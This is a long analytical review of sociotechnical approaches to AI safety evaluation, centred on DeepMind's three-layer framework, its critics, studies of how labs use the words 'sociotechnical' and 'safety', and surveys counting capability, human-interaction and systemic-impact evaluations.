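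Both sides of this conflict appear in the DeepMind taxonomy. It lists "unfair capability distribution", such as worse output for non-English prompts, and misappropriation, which includes using data from minority groups insensitively or without consent. A community that keeps its recordings out of the training data avoids the misappropriation, but evaluations may then show that the model serves that community badly. Weidinger and colleagues say that worse performance counts only if it harms the group, but someone has to judge whether it does. More precise measurement of either harm would not settle who should make that judgment.

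Berman and colleagues therefore want governance to come before evaluation. Communities that a system affects should help decide how to balance its impacts, and stakeholders or governments should lead the monitoring. Taxonomies would remain one useful source of information. Berman and colleagues also cite environmental policy as a warning, because the dominance of cost-benefit analysis there has led assessors to express the worth of the environment in money.

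Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) give a good reply in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*. They accept that worthwhile values can conflict, but they don't think this is a reason to avoid numbers. Suppose someone plots every available model by its accuracy and its fairness. A model is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other model beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Any model off the frontier is a poor choice, and choosing one on it implies some weighting of error against unfairness, even if nobody has written the weighting down. Quantifying the trade-off lets people see it and argue about it. They add that no rule can pick the right point on the frontier for every situation.

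This works well when people agree on what the axes should be. In the language case, they disagree about whether an outside company's performance in Māori should be an axis, and a developer who draws the graph has already decided that it should. A community deciding for itself whether to share its data might still want to know how much performance it would give up by withholding it.

One difficulty with "governance first" is deciding who speaks for a community, and Berman and colleagues leave the practical recommendations to others. Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a meeting at Stanford in November 2023, where Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that even the definition of a risk depends on who holds power. Png wanted people in the Global South to share in the design and governance of AI, but recognised that it was unclear whom to approach in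 many of the places that currently have little power. Participants also asked how to stop long consultations from delaying justice.

Even so, this is the most serious objection to the framework as a sociotechnical proposal, because better measurement cannot resolve it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that a threshold for "safe enough" must be set through a legitimate process. They do not ask the same of the taxonomy, which they assembled from the research literature, even though it determines which harms will have thresholds.

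### Leaving society to someone else

The framework relies on third parties to evaluate systemic impact, which a suspicious reader may see as letting labs test their models and ignore the effects on society. Chen and Metcalf say a sociotechnical view should do the opposite, because it undermines the belief that developers' responsibility for a product ends when they deploy it.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, describes a similar shift of responsibility onto users. Dobbe argues that if a developer can foresee that a system will malfunction in ordinary use, nobody should call the result "unintended harm" and focus on what the user meant to do. Ordinary users seldom know enough to spot the fault. Some researchers call such a user a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

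The reply is that the critics themselves want outsiders to do the judging. Berman and colleagues want stakeholders or governments to lead, and the Stanford audience was uneasy about labs taking on the public's role. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote the framework with others, presented a DeepMind project there called STELA. Its researchers held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States and distilled the discussions into rules for a language model. These rules differed in important ways from developers' own, and participants said the process helped them feel empowered. The audience questioned how much legitimacy the rules could have when a leading AI developer had run the study and its researchers had drafted them, and asked whether advocacy groups should have been present. Marchal and Gabriel acknowledged the concern that private companies might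 not be the right bodies to lead such processes.

A lab looks self-serving if it studies its own effects on society, but irresponsible if it leaves that work to others. Dividing the work resolves this problem, because evaluating a system, supplying the data and acting on the result are separate jobs. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues describe how medicine divides them. Manufacturers, health providers and patients have to report adverse events to regulatory agencies, so outsiders can judge a product while its makers still have to share what they know. In the United States, a database of these reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

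The 2023 framework recommends logging incidents after a release, but it does not oblige labs to give outsiders the data they would need. At the Stanford workshop, Rishi Bommasani presented an index that rated AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. None of the developers disclosed the downstream impact of its flagship model.

Weidinger and colleagues say that every actor has some responsibility at every layer, and that interactions between the layers are often "still within the control" of developers. The charge of disowning responsibility is therefore unfair to what they wrote. But nothing in the framework would stop a lab that wanted to disown the outer layers from following the division of labour and ignoring those statements.

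### Engineers' ideas or sociologists' ideas

The framework's central claim, about context, comes from system safety, and Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical approaches. DeepMind may therefore have taken little from constructivism. That would weaken much of the case against the layers, which assumes that DeepMind took a constructivist idea and watered it down.

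The two traditions do differ. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, recommended System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from system safety. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map how the parts of the system control one another, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how these could lead to a loss. Valenzuela and Harding report that the method assumes analysts already know which losses they care about and have some control over the system, so it can obscure other losses and may work poorly for something as open-ended as a chatbot. A constructivist would first ask how those losses got onto the list, though an engineer can do a great deal of useful work without asking that.

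The framework's lineage is only a partial defence, however, because the framework also draws on Selbst and colleagues, and through them on science studies. Other researchers have deliberately brought the traditions together. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on the insight from science studies that every technological system is political, and concludes that making one safe for everybody it affects requires continuing participation by citizens. It proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after developers commit to particular values, an approach DeepMind could also have borrowed.

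Because the framework appeals to system safety, people can also judge it by that field's standards, which Dobbe shows are demanding. Dobbe criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025, rather than DeepMind. Dobbe argues that the report mistakes the reliability of a model's outputs for safety, a confusion Leveson warned about. A facial recognition system can be accurate and still help someone persecute a minority. Safety also does not always require high reliability. Pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather, so a wrong forecast need not endanger a flight.

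DeepMind's framework does well on this point, because it states plainly that capability tests alone cannot establish safety, but it does worse on where it draws the boundary of the system. The International AI Safety Report defines a "system" as AI models combined with components such as interfaces and filters, leaving out the user. Dobbe objects that this boundary is too tight and hides possible remedies, such as training requirements, working protocols or a ban on some uses. DeepMind draws much the same boundary by defining an AI system as a trained model with its filters.

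Dobbe also insists that engineers should set safety goals for the whole system in its setting, then derive from them what each component has to do. That is difficult with a general-purpose model, whose makers do not know all the settings in advance. Weidinger and colleagues suggest inventing hypothetical applications, starting with high-risk ones, and mapping the steps a user would take in each, though they admit that this cannot replace evaluation of actual use. Dobbe goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms and arguing that it would be more logical to use something simpler in many safety-critical settings. Evaluators using the framework can find that a model is unsafe for some purpose. But they start with an AI system and a harm to look for, so they are unlikely to ask whether the job needed a general-purpose model.

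### What labs and their critics have done together

The two sides are often closer than these objections suggest. In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They pointed out that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises the aim as situating AI's risks within the broader systems it belongs to. Weidinger and colleagues cited the editorial three months later as one of their sources for the "sociotechnical gap", so in this case, at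 least, a lab's researchers quickly took up a public criticism and credited it.

Lazar also co-organised the Stanford workshop, which brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The most striking sign of convergence there was an earlier mathematical result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person's welfare depends on several independent features of the world, and an optimiser is given a target that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser will eventually make the person arbitrarily badly off, because it raises the features in its target by lowering the ones left out.

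Safety researchers use this result to explain why a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the proof also holds if each feature is something a different person cares about. If the designers of a recommender system ignore one group's concerns, that group ends up worse off than before, rather than merely missing out on the benefits. Members of the audience replied that the features may not be independent in real systems, in which case the conclusion might not follow. Still, a formal argument from AI safety had led to a position on inclusion that many fairness researchers already held for other reasons.

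Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a benchmark. The audience worried that keeping only rules with broad agreement would favour the majority, and Ganguli welcomed the criticism. In another session, participants warned against "premature operationalization". Their example was that researchers often reduce intersectionality to a very thin formula, when the concept describes how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine in ways that neither explains alone. Agre made much the same complaint about "planning" in 1997, but this time people from the labs took part in the discussion.

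Other papers have also found common ground. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* notes that groups with different priorities have clashed, but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want from AI. *Toward an evaluation science* goes further, because researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face and three American universities wrote it together. It calls for a broader sociotechnical lens, citing Selbst and colleagues as well as Chen and Metcalf.

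Weidinger, Raji and colleagues also give institutions more weight than the 2023 framework did. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the American road safety agency, whose monitoring had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. An agency that can force a recall has the kind of power that the 2023 framework left with the company deploying the AI.

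This shift is more than a change of vocabulary, but it has gone further on some questions than on others. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues say a mature science of evaluation needs testable hypotheses, and instruments that give consistent, generalisable results. An ethnographer who spent a year watching nurses use a chatbot might learn a lot about its safety and still struggle to meet those requirements.

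### Critics as part of the industry's project

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and two colleagues, 2026) interprets work like this much less favourably, arguing that critics of AI often end up helping the industry they criticise. Janet Vertesi and danah boyd had both worked with Selbst on the fairness paper that DeepMind drew on in 2023.

Vertesi and colleagues use "the Project of AI" to mean the effort by AI companies and their financiers to gain control of money, chips, data centres and labour. They use "decoy" for anything that draws critics' attention away from this effort while also advancing it. Decoys need not be deliberate, and well-meaning critics create some. They identify five decoys, which concern what AI "really" is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it.

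The decoy that matters for the layers is the safety decoy, which treats safety as a question of "contextual use and technical details" while ignoring the growth of the companies' power. Vertesi and colleagues thus count attention to context as part of the decoy, whereas most sociotechnical critics complain that labs look only at technical details and neglect context. On their view, DeepMind could study human interaction thoroughly and still not address the important matters. Participation does not help either, because consulting communities about how to shape an AI system enrols more people in building a future that the companies have already chosen.

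The framework is somewhat more open to these concerns than this suggests. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluation at the systemic impact layer can identify who captures the most value from AI. But they treat this as an effect to measure, and do not ask the same question about the labs' own investors and business deals.

One weakness of the decoy argument is that it covers almost everything. Vertesi and colleagues call chatbot-assisted suicide a reprehensible harm, but say that even attention to it is enrolled in the Project of AI. It is hard to see what a researcher who wanted to prevent such deaths should do differently. Their argument relies on social theory and examples, and they do not measure whether safety work has drawn effort away from, say, antitrust enforcement. They say they do not wish to denigrate existing research, but their argument seems to imply that much of that research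 is misdirected.

Watson and colleagues had already defended what they call "sociotechnical pragmatism", a position between a dogmatic faith that better technology will solve social problems and a scepticism that always puts technology's harms first. They argue that strong sceptics deny that anyone can establish the relevant facts or find values by which to judge them, and so have no basis for recommending one policy over another. They attribute such views to the sociology of scientific knowledge, the field from which Pinch and Bijker took their rule of symmetry.

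That is a poor description of both the bicycle study, in which the air tyre really was faster, and the work of Vertesi and colleagues. They make factual claims throughout and recommend specific policies, including higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement. They prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act to its AI Act because the former regulates how dominant companies may deal with others rather than focusing on the product.

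The pragmatists have a stronger case when they insist on comparing an AI system with whatever people would use in its place. Watson and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers and school funding in the United States, where the alternative to an algorithm is often a set of crude categories that group together people with different levels of need. For a family waiting for a voucher, it matters which method identifies need more accurately, whoever owns the software. The family might learn this from a careful evaluation, but not from an argument about the concentration of power.

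Watson and colleagues are less convincing about who gets to ask the questions. They want stakeholders to influence the choice of trade-offs through informed and honest discussion, and they acknowledge that auditors may go easy on companies whose business they want to keep. But a company may be able to ignore that discussion, which is the problem Vertesi and colleagues start from. Workshops and joint papers can't settle the disagreement, because a lab would take part in them whether it was learning from its critics or only keeping them busy. To tell which it was doing, one would have to know whether any of the critics' findings had changed what the company released.

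## Studies of what researchers and companies mean by “sociotechnical” and “safety”

Outsiders can rarely see whether a critic's findings changed what a company released, but they can read what it publishes. Several groups of researchers have studied how people use the words "sociotechnical" and "safety". Most conclude that the words have become vague, or that their meaning has shifted in ways that suit AI companies.

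### A word with several meanings

Chen and Metcalf wrote in May 2024 that "sociotechnical" may be one of the most misunderstood terms in AI policy. Governments and companies increasingly used the term but meant different things by it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights left it undefined. Some defined it as the interaction between technology and society, which Chen and Metcalf called accurate but banal. Others used it as the opposite of "techno-solutionism", the belief that social problems have simple technical solutions.

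Their examples from companies include web pages by Microsoft and Google Research, and OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Superalignment, a project to control future AI systems much smarter than people. They list the DeepMind framework separately, among works that use the word to refer to the harms that algorithms cause and the practices meant to prevent them.

Chen and Metcalf's most serious charge is that some technologists use "sociotechnical" to dismiss difficult social questions as outside engineers' responsibility. That would reverse the word's meaning, because anyone who treats people and machinery as one unit is responsible for both. But they present this as a cynical reading, say only that it has "arguably" happened, and name nobody who has done it. They also thank Laura Weidinger, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, for comments on a draft. Their footnotes provide good evidence that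 the word's meaning varies, but hardly any that a particular lab abuses it.

Using "sociotechnical" loosely can still do damage, because the strict meaning helps people decide what to study. Chen and Metcalf describe a machine learning program that helped staff at Duke University Hospital recognise sepsis, a dangerous condition that is hard to diagnose. The designers had modelled doctors' diagnostic skill and overlooked the nurses and technicians who would do most of the interpreting of the program. Researchers who studied the program and the staff as one system found that the program was effective partly because the staff had adapted their work to it. Someone who took "sociotechnical" to mean "ethical" or "messy" would have had no particular reason to study the nurses.

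In 2023, two committees of the European Parliament proposed that standards under the EU's AI Act should consider the "sociotechnical aspects" of an AI system. The proposal failed, and the Act's final text focuses on technical standards. If it had passed, regulators would have had to decide what "sociotechnical" required of a company.

By 2026, researchers were using a newer phrase, "sociotechnical alignment", in at least two ways. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) uses it for aligning whole systems of people, institutions and machines with collective welfare, which involves asking whose intentions developers encode and how power is distributed. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) uses it for specifying and evaluating socially desirable behaviour by AI systems, and argues that researchers seldom make clear what "socially desirable" means. The difference matters because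 a lab could retrain a model to behave more acceptably, whereas aligning institutions with collective welfare might require the lab to give up some of its own power.

### Sorting the research literature

In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) set out to map these meanings more systematically. In October 2024 they searched three academic databases for publications that mentioned both AI and "sociotechnical", with or without the hyphen, and found 1,525 articles. They screen the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining articles in full and write a memo on each, covering how its authors understand the term, what they include in the system and what methods they use. At the planned rate of 100 articles every two weeks, this would take about seven months.

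Their April 2025 workshop paper covers only how authors understand the term. It describes three "modes of engagement". In the instrumental mode, people adopt the word to make a technical product more marketable, legitimate or compliant, with little interest in the theory. They might add a checklist of social considerations at the end of a project, or publish ethical principles with no means of carrying them out.

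Researchers in the implementation-oriented mode try to change how people build and use AI, for instance by involving the public in design or by auditing a system where it is used. They find it hard to turn abstract theory into working methods and to reconcile standard procedures with local differences. Writers in the critical mode use science studies, critical theory and system safety to challenge the assumptions and power relations behind AI. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that this work can become insular and fail to offer usable alternatives.

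These findings are preliminary. Mehrotra and colleagues do not say how many articles belong to each mode, so they have no figures to support their statement that the terminology has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Their selection rules also make this claim hard to test. They exclude articles that use "sociotechnical" only as a descriptive adjective, which is how people mostly use a buzzword. They also exclude work that was not peer reviewed, and so miss the blog posts, preprints and system cards in which labs report much of their safety work.

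Some of the support for the instrumental mode is thin. Mehrotra and colleagues accuse companies of using sociotechnical language for "ethical white washing", citing a LinkedIn post by their co-author Roel Dobbe. They also say that the EU's AI Act has encouraged superficial use of sociotechnical frameworks, but they cite Chen and Metcalf, who report only that legislators kept the sociotechnical requirement out of the Act.

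In February 2026, a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi took up the project's theme under almost the same title. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an account by ICAI, a Dutch consortium of AI labs, repeats the 2025 paper's claim that people use the term more but agree less on its meaning. It does not mention a completed review or give any counts.

### Where the DeepMind framework fits

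The DeepMind framework shows how difficult the three modes are to apply. The review would have excluded it as a preprint, but of the three modes, it fits the implementation-oriented one best. Weidinger and colleagues try to turn a theory about context into practical evaluations, and they argue at length that this is "tractable". They want evaluations to become more standardised but also insist that the setting determines whether a capability does harm. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this tension as typical of the implementation-oriented mode. However, they reserve that mode for work that goes beyond rhetoric to experimental implementation, and the DeepMind paper proposes measures without trying them out.

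Other features of the DeepMind framework look instrumental. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, people in this mode pick out the social factors they can easily measure and leave technical practice undisturbed. The framework keeps existing capability tests and adds further tests around them. It also includes little on evaluating the lab itself. Weidinger and colleagues mention that a broader safety audit might examine an organisation's governance, but treat that as an addition to safety evaluation. However, they explain the theory they borrow and want evaluation results to be able to stop a release, which would greatly disturb technical practice.

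The paper also has critical elements. It calls AI systems political and denies that evaluation can be neutral. Mehrotra and colleagues associate its main theory, system safety, with the critical mode. But critical writers also question the separation of "social" from "technical", and the framework's layers keep the two separate.

The difficulty comes partly from how the categories are defined. Mehrotra and colleagues define the critical mode mostly by its ideas, which a reader can find in a text. They define the instrumental mode largely by its purpose, such as gaining legitimacy, and the implementation-oriented mode by whether it meaningfully reshapes AI development. Two readers could agree about the content of the DeepMind paper but classify it differently because they disagree about why DeepMind published it or what effect it had.

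### How labs used the word in 2026

Microsoft is among the companies that use "sociotechnical" most prominently. Hanna Wallach founded Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center in 2022 to guide "the sociotechnical alignment of AI systems", according to the center's web page, *STAC*. The team includes linguists as well as computer scientists, and it particularly emphasizes measuring AI systems' risks, capabilities and performance.

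In the undated Microsoft article *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, Wallach says that nobody can understand the technical and social aspects of AI separately. Chen and Metcalf define the sociotechnical perspective in almost the same words. Wallach applies the idea to measuring what the article calls "fuzzy human concepts", such as fairness and psychological safety.

This is a serious use of the word, based on a particular kind of social science. Microsoft Research singles out measurement theory, which is used to check whether a score captures the concept it is named after. Such checks address part of Agre's complaint about technical terms, but they do not settle who should decide what fairness means.

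Other texts used "sociotechnical" more loosely or not at all. An advert on a job board in June 2026 sought a research scientist at Google DeepMind to develop methods and tools "to explore new sociotechnical AI systems". On the strict meaning, every AI system is sociotechnical, so the adjective does not narrow down which systems the scientist would work on. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the company's societal impacts team studies "how AI affects people, both individually and collectively". This is close to the outer layers of the DeepMind framework, but it does not use the word "sociotechnical".

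These examples are too few to show how often labs use "sociotechnical" or which meaning is most common. But counting the word would be a poor way to find sociotechnical work, because it would pick up the DeepMind advert and miss Anthropic's description of its team.

### What happened to the engineers' word "safety"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or replacing the established engineering meaning of "safety". In fields such as nuclear power, engineers make a system safe by reducing the risk of harm to people, the environment and important assets to a level they judge tolerable for its specific use. AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions or that its dangerous capabilities do not spread. Dobbe made a similar complaint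 about the International AI Safety Report.

Their clearest example is the "safety case". Traditionally, people first settle how much risk society will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers then need requirements for the equipment that keeps risk within the agreed limit. The strictest level of one common four-level scale allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The safety case, which comes next, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its requirements in a particular setting. Regulators often use it to decide whether to approve the system.

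In its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this gets the order wrong, because the target should first be set by judging how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. A company that sets its target while making its own safety case can end up deciding for everyone else how much danger is acceptable.

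They make a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas an AI developer's red team probes only the model. The older cybersecurity exercise is more sociotechnical because it tests staff and procedures as well as software.

A constructivist would expect the meaning of "safety" to change, but Khlaaf and Myers West mainly object to who is changing it. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. This argument about authority is strong, and it applies even if a lab's new definitions are sensible.

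The argument about motive is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers intend their terms to signal compliance with established standards, but comparing definitions cannot establish that intention, because researchers entering a new field often borrow its words carelessly. DeepMind's phrase about the robustness target also refers to the deployment context, so the company has not entirely abandoned the traditional concern with specific uses. The danger of confusion is greatest in military cases, which concern Khlaaf and Myers West most. An official who approves a weapons system may assume that a document called a safety case has met the usual military standards.

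The example also shows the risk of judging a lab by one document, since Khlaaf and Myers West accuse DeepMind of neglecting the principle its 2023 paper is based on.

### Responsibility and accountability in company documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined a larger set of company documents. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots were widely used, and dropped Microsoft because its documents mostly addressed business customers. They searched each company's website through Google for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and removed duplicates, marketing and material by outside authors. The final 75 documents are 38 news updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and nine help or research pages.

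They used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how language establishes power and makes it seem legitimate. The first author drafted a list of codes, or labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", from a random selection of the documents. Two of the authors then separately coded small batches from each company and revised the list. The first author applied the final list to all the documents, adding codes for recurring ways of presenting safety, such as "Cautious Innovation".

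Their main finding depends on a distinction between responsibility and accountability. Responsibility here means a duty to prevent future harm, and the companies spread it widely. They described their own testing and safety committees, asked governments to act, and invited researchers and civil society to help. They also gave users duties. Google prohibited certain uses in its policies, and in another document it discussed how people might trust an AI system too much.

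Accountability means having to explain and justify harm that has already happened. De and colleagues found that the documents were vague about accountability and did not make clear who would face consequences. When Google did discuss legal liability, it advised governments to be cautious, warning that the wrong rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

Anthropic compared evaluating AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. De and colleagues think such comparisons make a company's authority over AI seem legitimate. The comparisons could also work against a company, since reactors and airliners need approval that regulators can refuse.

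The finding about accountability is plausible, and anyone can check it against the documents and codes that De and colleagues published. But they do not report how many of the 75 documents fit each pattern, and a search engine's ranking favours prominent pages over current or binding ones. One OpenAI page in the collection still listed GPT-4 as the company's latest model. They finished collecting by July 2025, so the study does not cover 2026. A company might also set out its legal obligations in contracts or court filings rather than blog posts.

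The seven search words did not include "sociotechnical". De and colleagues apply that concept in their own analysis of the documents, by treating safety as a social and political matter. Their study is therefore evidence of how companies present safety, but not of how companies use the word "sociotechnical".

### Inferring motives from words

De and colleagues also argue that companies can appropriate the language of participation to reinforce their own authority, which comes close to a charge of co-optation. Their leading example is Anthropic, which said that it welcomed collaboration from across the AI field, but also that regulation should be "as surgical as possible".

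These statements come from different documents and are consistent, since a company may want outside researchers' help and still prefer narrow laws. The document about regulation also urged governments to act promptly. De and colleagues themselves report that the companies supported some enforceable rules, such as requirements to publish their risk policies and test results.

An OpenAI statement is harder to interpret. The company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. It therefore releases systems gradually and improves them as it learns from their use. Downer reached a similar conclusion about jet engines. But De and colleagues think companies give themselves room to fail by stressing unpredictability. Unpredictability could also be used to justify testing an unfinished product on the public.

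The wording fits both interpretations. Choosing between them would require knowing what OpenAI did when use revealed a problem, and whether it had ever held back a profitable release for that reason. Even then, the same decision might have come from concern for users, fear of a lawsuit or both. De and colleagues recommend ethnographic research with developers inside the companies, because public documents leave out internal practices and informal discussions.

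## Counts of which evaluations exist and which ones labs publish

The practice test is whether anyone evaluates the outer layers, and the most direct way to find out is to count the evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues did this in the 2023 paper that proposed the layers. Later studies have repeated the count with better searches or counted something slightly different.

### The DeepMind surveys

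Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that presented an evaluation and reported results from a generative AI system. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, such as a benchmark, or the use of a method, such as red teaming or a study of people using a system. The researchers then coded each evaluation by the kind of output it examined, the area of harm and the layer.

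According to Weidinger and Isaac's summary, capability evaluations made up 85.6 percent of the collection, human interaction evaluations 9.1 percent and systemic impact evaluations 5.3 percent. Only about one in seven therefore covered anything beyond the model. Three-quarters of the evaluations examined text, four evaluations examined audio, and none examined video.

Coverage could be narrow even for harms with many evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out. Sixty of these covered only text, and about one in six measured associations between binary gender and occupation. They found much less coverage of disability, age, religion, nationality or social class.

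The 2023 collection depended on what one group of researchers happened to know. A largely overlapping team searched more systematically in the peer-reviewed version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases and policy organisations' websites for work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They also read the technical documents of major models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form.

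This produced more than 200 evaluations, 95 of them on representation and toxicity. The rise from 83 to 95 doesn't measure how fast the field was growing, because the search method changed and the cut-off moved by only two months. The focus on gender and occupation was no weaker, at 23 percent of the category.

The shortage in the outer layers also persisted, but it varied by type of harm. Rauh and colleagues found that outer-layer evaluations made up a larger share of those for socioeconomic and environmental harms, and of those for harms to human autonomy, such as a system exploiting a user's trust. Both areas had few evaluations of any kind. The overall percentages therefore partly reflect how many bias and toxicity benchmarks researchers had written.

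In a collection of 200, 5.3 percent is only ten or eleven evaluations. The boundaries between layers are gradual, so recoding a few borderline cases would change that figure noticeably, but it would take a great many to make the outer layers look well covered.

Rauh and colleagues also widened the definition of an "AI system" to include complete applications built on a model. The 2023 paper's definition covered only the trained model and its filters. The new definition fits the argument about context better, but most of the evaluations they found still tested a model by itself.

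### Social impact reporting up to 2025

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger count that separates developers from outsiders. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after a release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the post-release sources.

They scored reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context.

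This study mostly measures how well developers report on the layer that already had the most evaluations, so it does not update the DeepMind percentages. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as loss of trust or growing inequality, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. They kept to subjects that a developer can often assess without knowing the application. The DeepMind framework still places two of these subjects in its outer layers, with harm to data workers at the human interaction layer and a data centre's effect on local water at the systemic impact layer.

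Even there, developers reported little. Their reports scored 0.77 on average, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers by subject, so those papers nearly always covered the subject being scored, whereas a developer's release report scored zero for every subject it omitted.

The trend in developers' reporting is easier to interpret because it comes from comparing release reports with one another. The averages below combine quarterly figures published by Reuel and colleagues, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

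| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Data and moderation labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting fell the most, mostly between 2022 and 2023. Bias reporting fell later and less steadily. It reached a low of 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 but was back at 1.09 a year later, so the decline may not continue.

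Some of the decline may come from a change in who was releasing models, since the dataset has more than four times as many models for 2024 as for 2022. But individual companies also reported less. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, then mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

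Google still had the highest average of the 16 developers compared directly, at 1.30. OpenAI scored 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, with zero for environmental costs. Google, whose researchers proposed the sociotechnical framework, therefore reported more than its competitors, at least on these subjects. But 1.30 is closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result, and the average includes models released before the framework existed.

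Outside evaluations showed no comparable downward trend. When Reuel and colleagues combined developer and outside evaluations, the level of detail peaked in 2024, and trends for the seven subjects went in different directions. Outsiders mostly studied American models, followed by Chinese ones, and were most thorough on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance.

Third parties published almost nothing on data and moderation labour, and developers covered it in only 8 percent of their reports. An outsider can prompt a public model and score its answers, but can't find out that way how many people labelled its data, or in which countries. Prompting doesn't reveal energy use either, and some data-centre operators won't disclose where their buildings are. This is awkward for the DeepMind framework, which relies on third parties to evaluate the layer where they most need facts from the developer.

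The scores measure how fully someone reported an evaluation, so a detailed account of a poor benchmark would get a 3. Reuel and colleagues also excluded joint work between labs and outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because it covered subjects like biosecurity. Those subjects now make up much of what labs publish about safety.

### Sorting current safety reports by layer

One simple way to sort a lab's tests is by what the evaluators observe. In capability tests, they observe the model and its outputs. In human interaction tests, they observe what people do, believe or experience. In systemic impact tests, they observe an institution, a market, a population or the natural environment.

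An evaluation's layer does not depend on its topic or on who runs it. Asking a model questions about suicide is a capability test, even though the subject concerns people.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one Gemini 4 model, Argon, with a card updated in October 2026. Google also published a longer document about Argon, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September. The table sorts some of these documents' headings, including all the ones that are hard to place.

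| Subject of the heading | Lab | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Google | Capability | Evaluators ask what the model can do |
| Jailbreaks, or prompts meant to get round safeguards | OpenAI | Capability | Would move outwards if evaluators studied the attackers' experience |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Google | Mainly capability | A trial with human participants would be human interaction |
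| Mental health, with simulated users | OpenAI | Capability | A program plays the user |
| Errors in cases that users flagged | OpenAI | Capability | Users supply the cases, but evaluators score the model |
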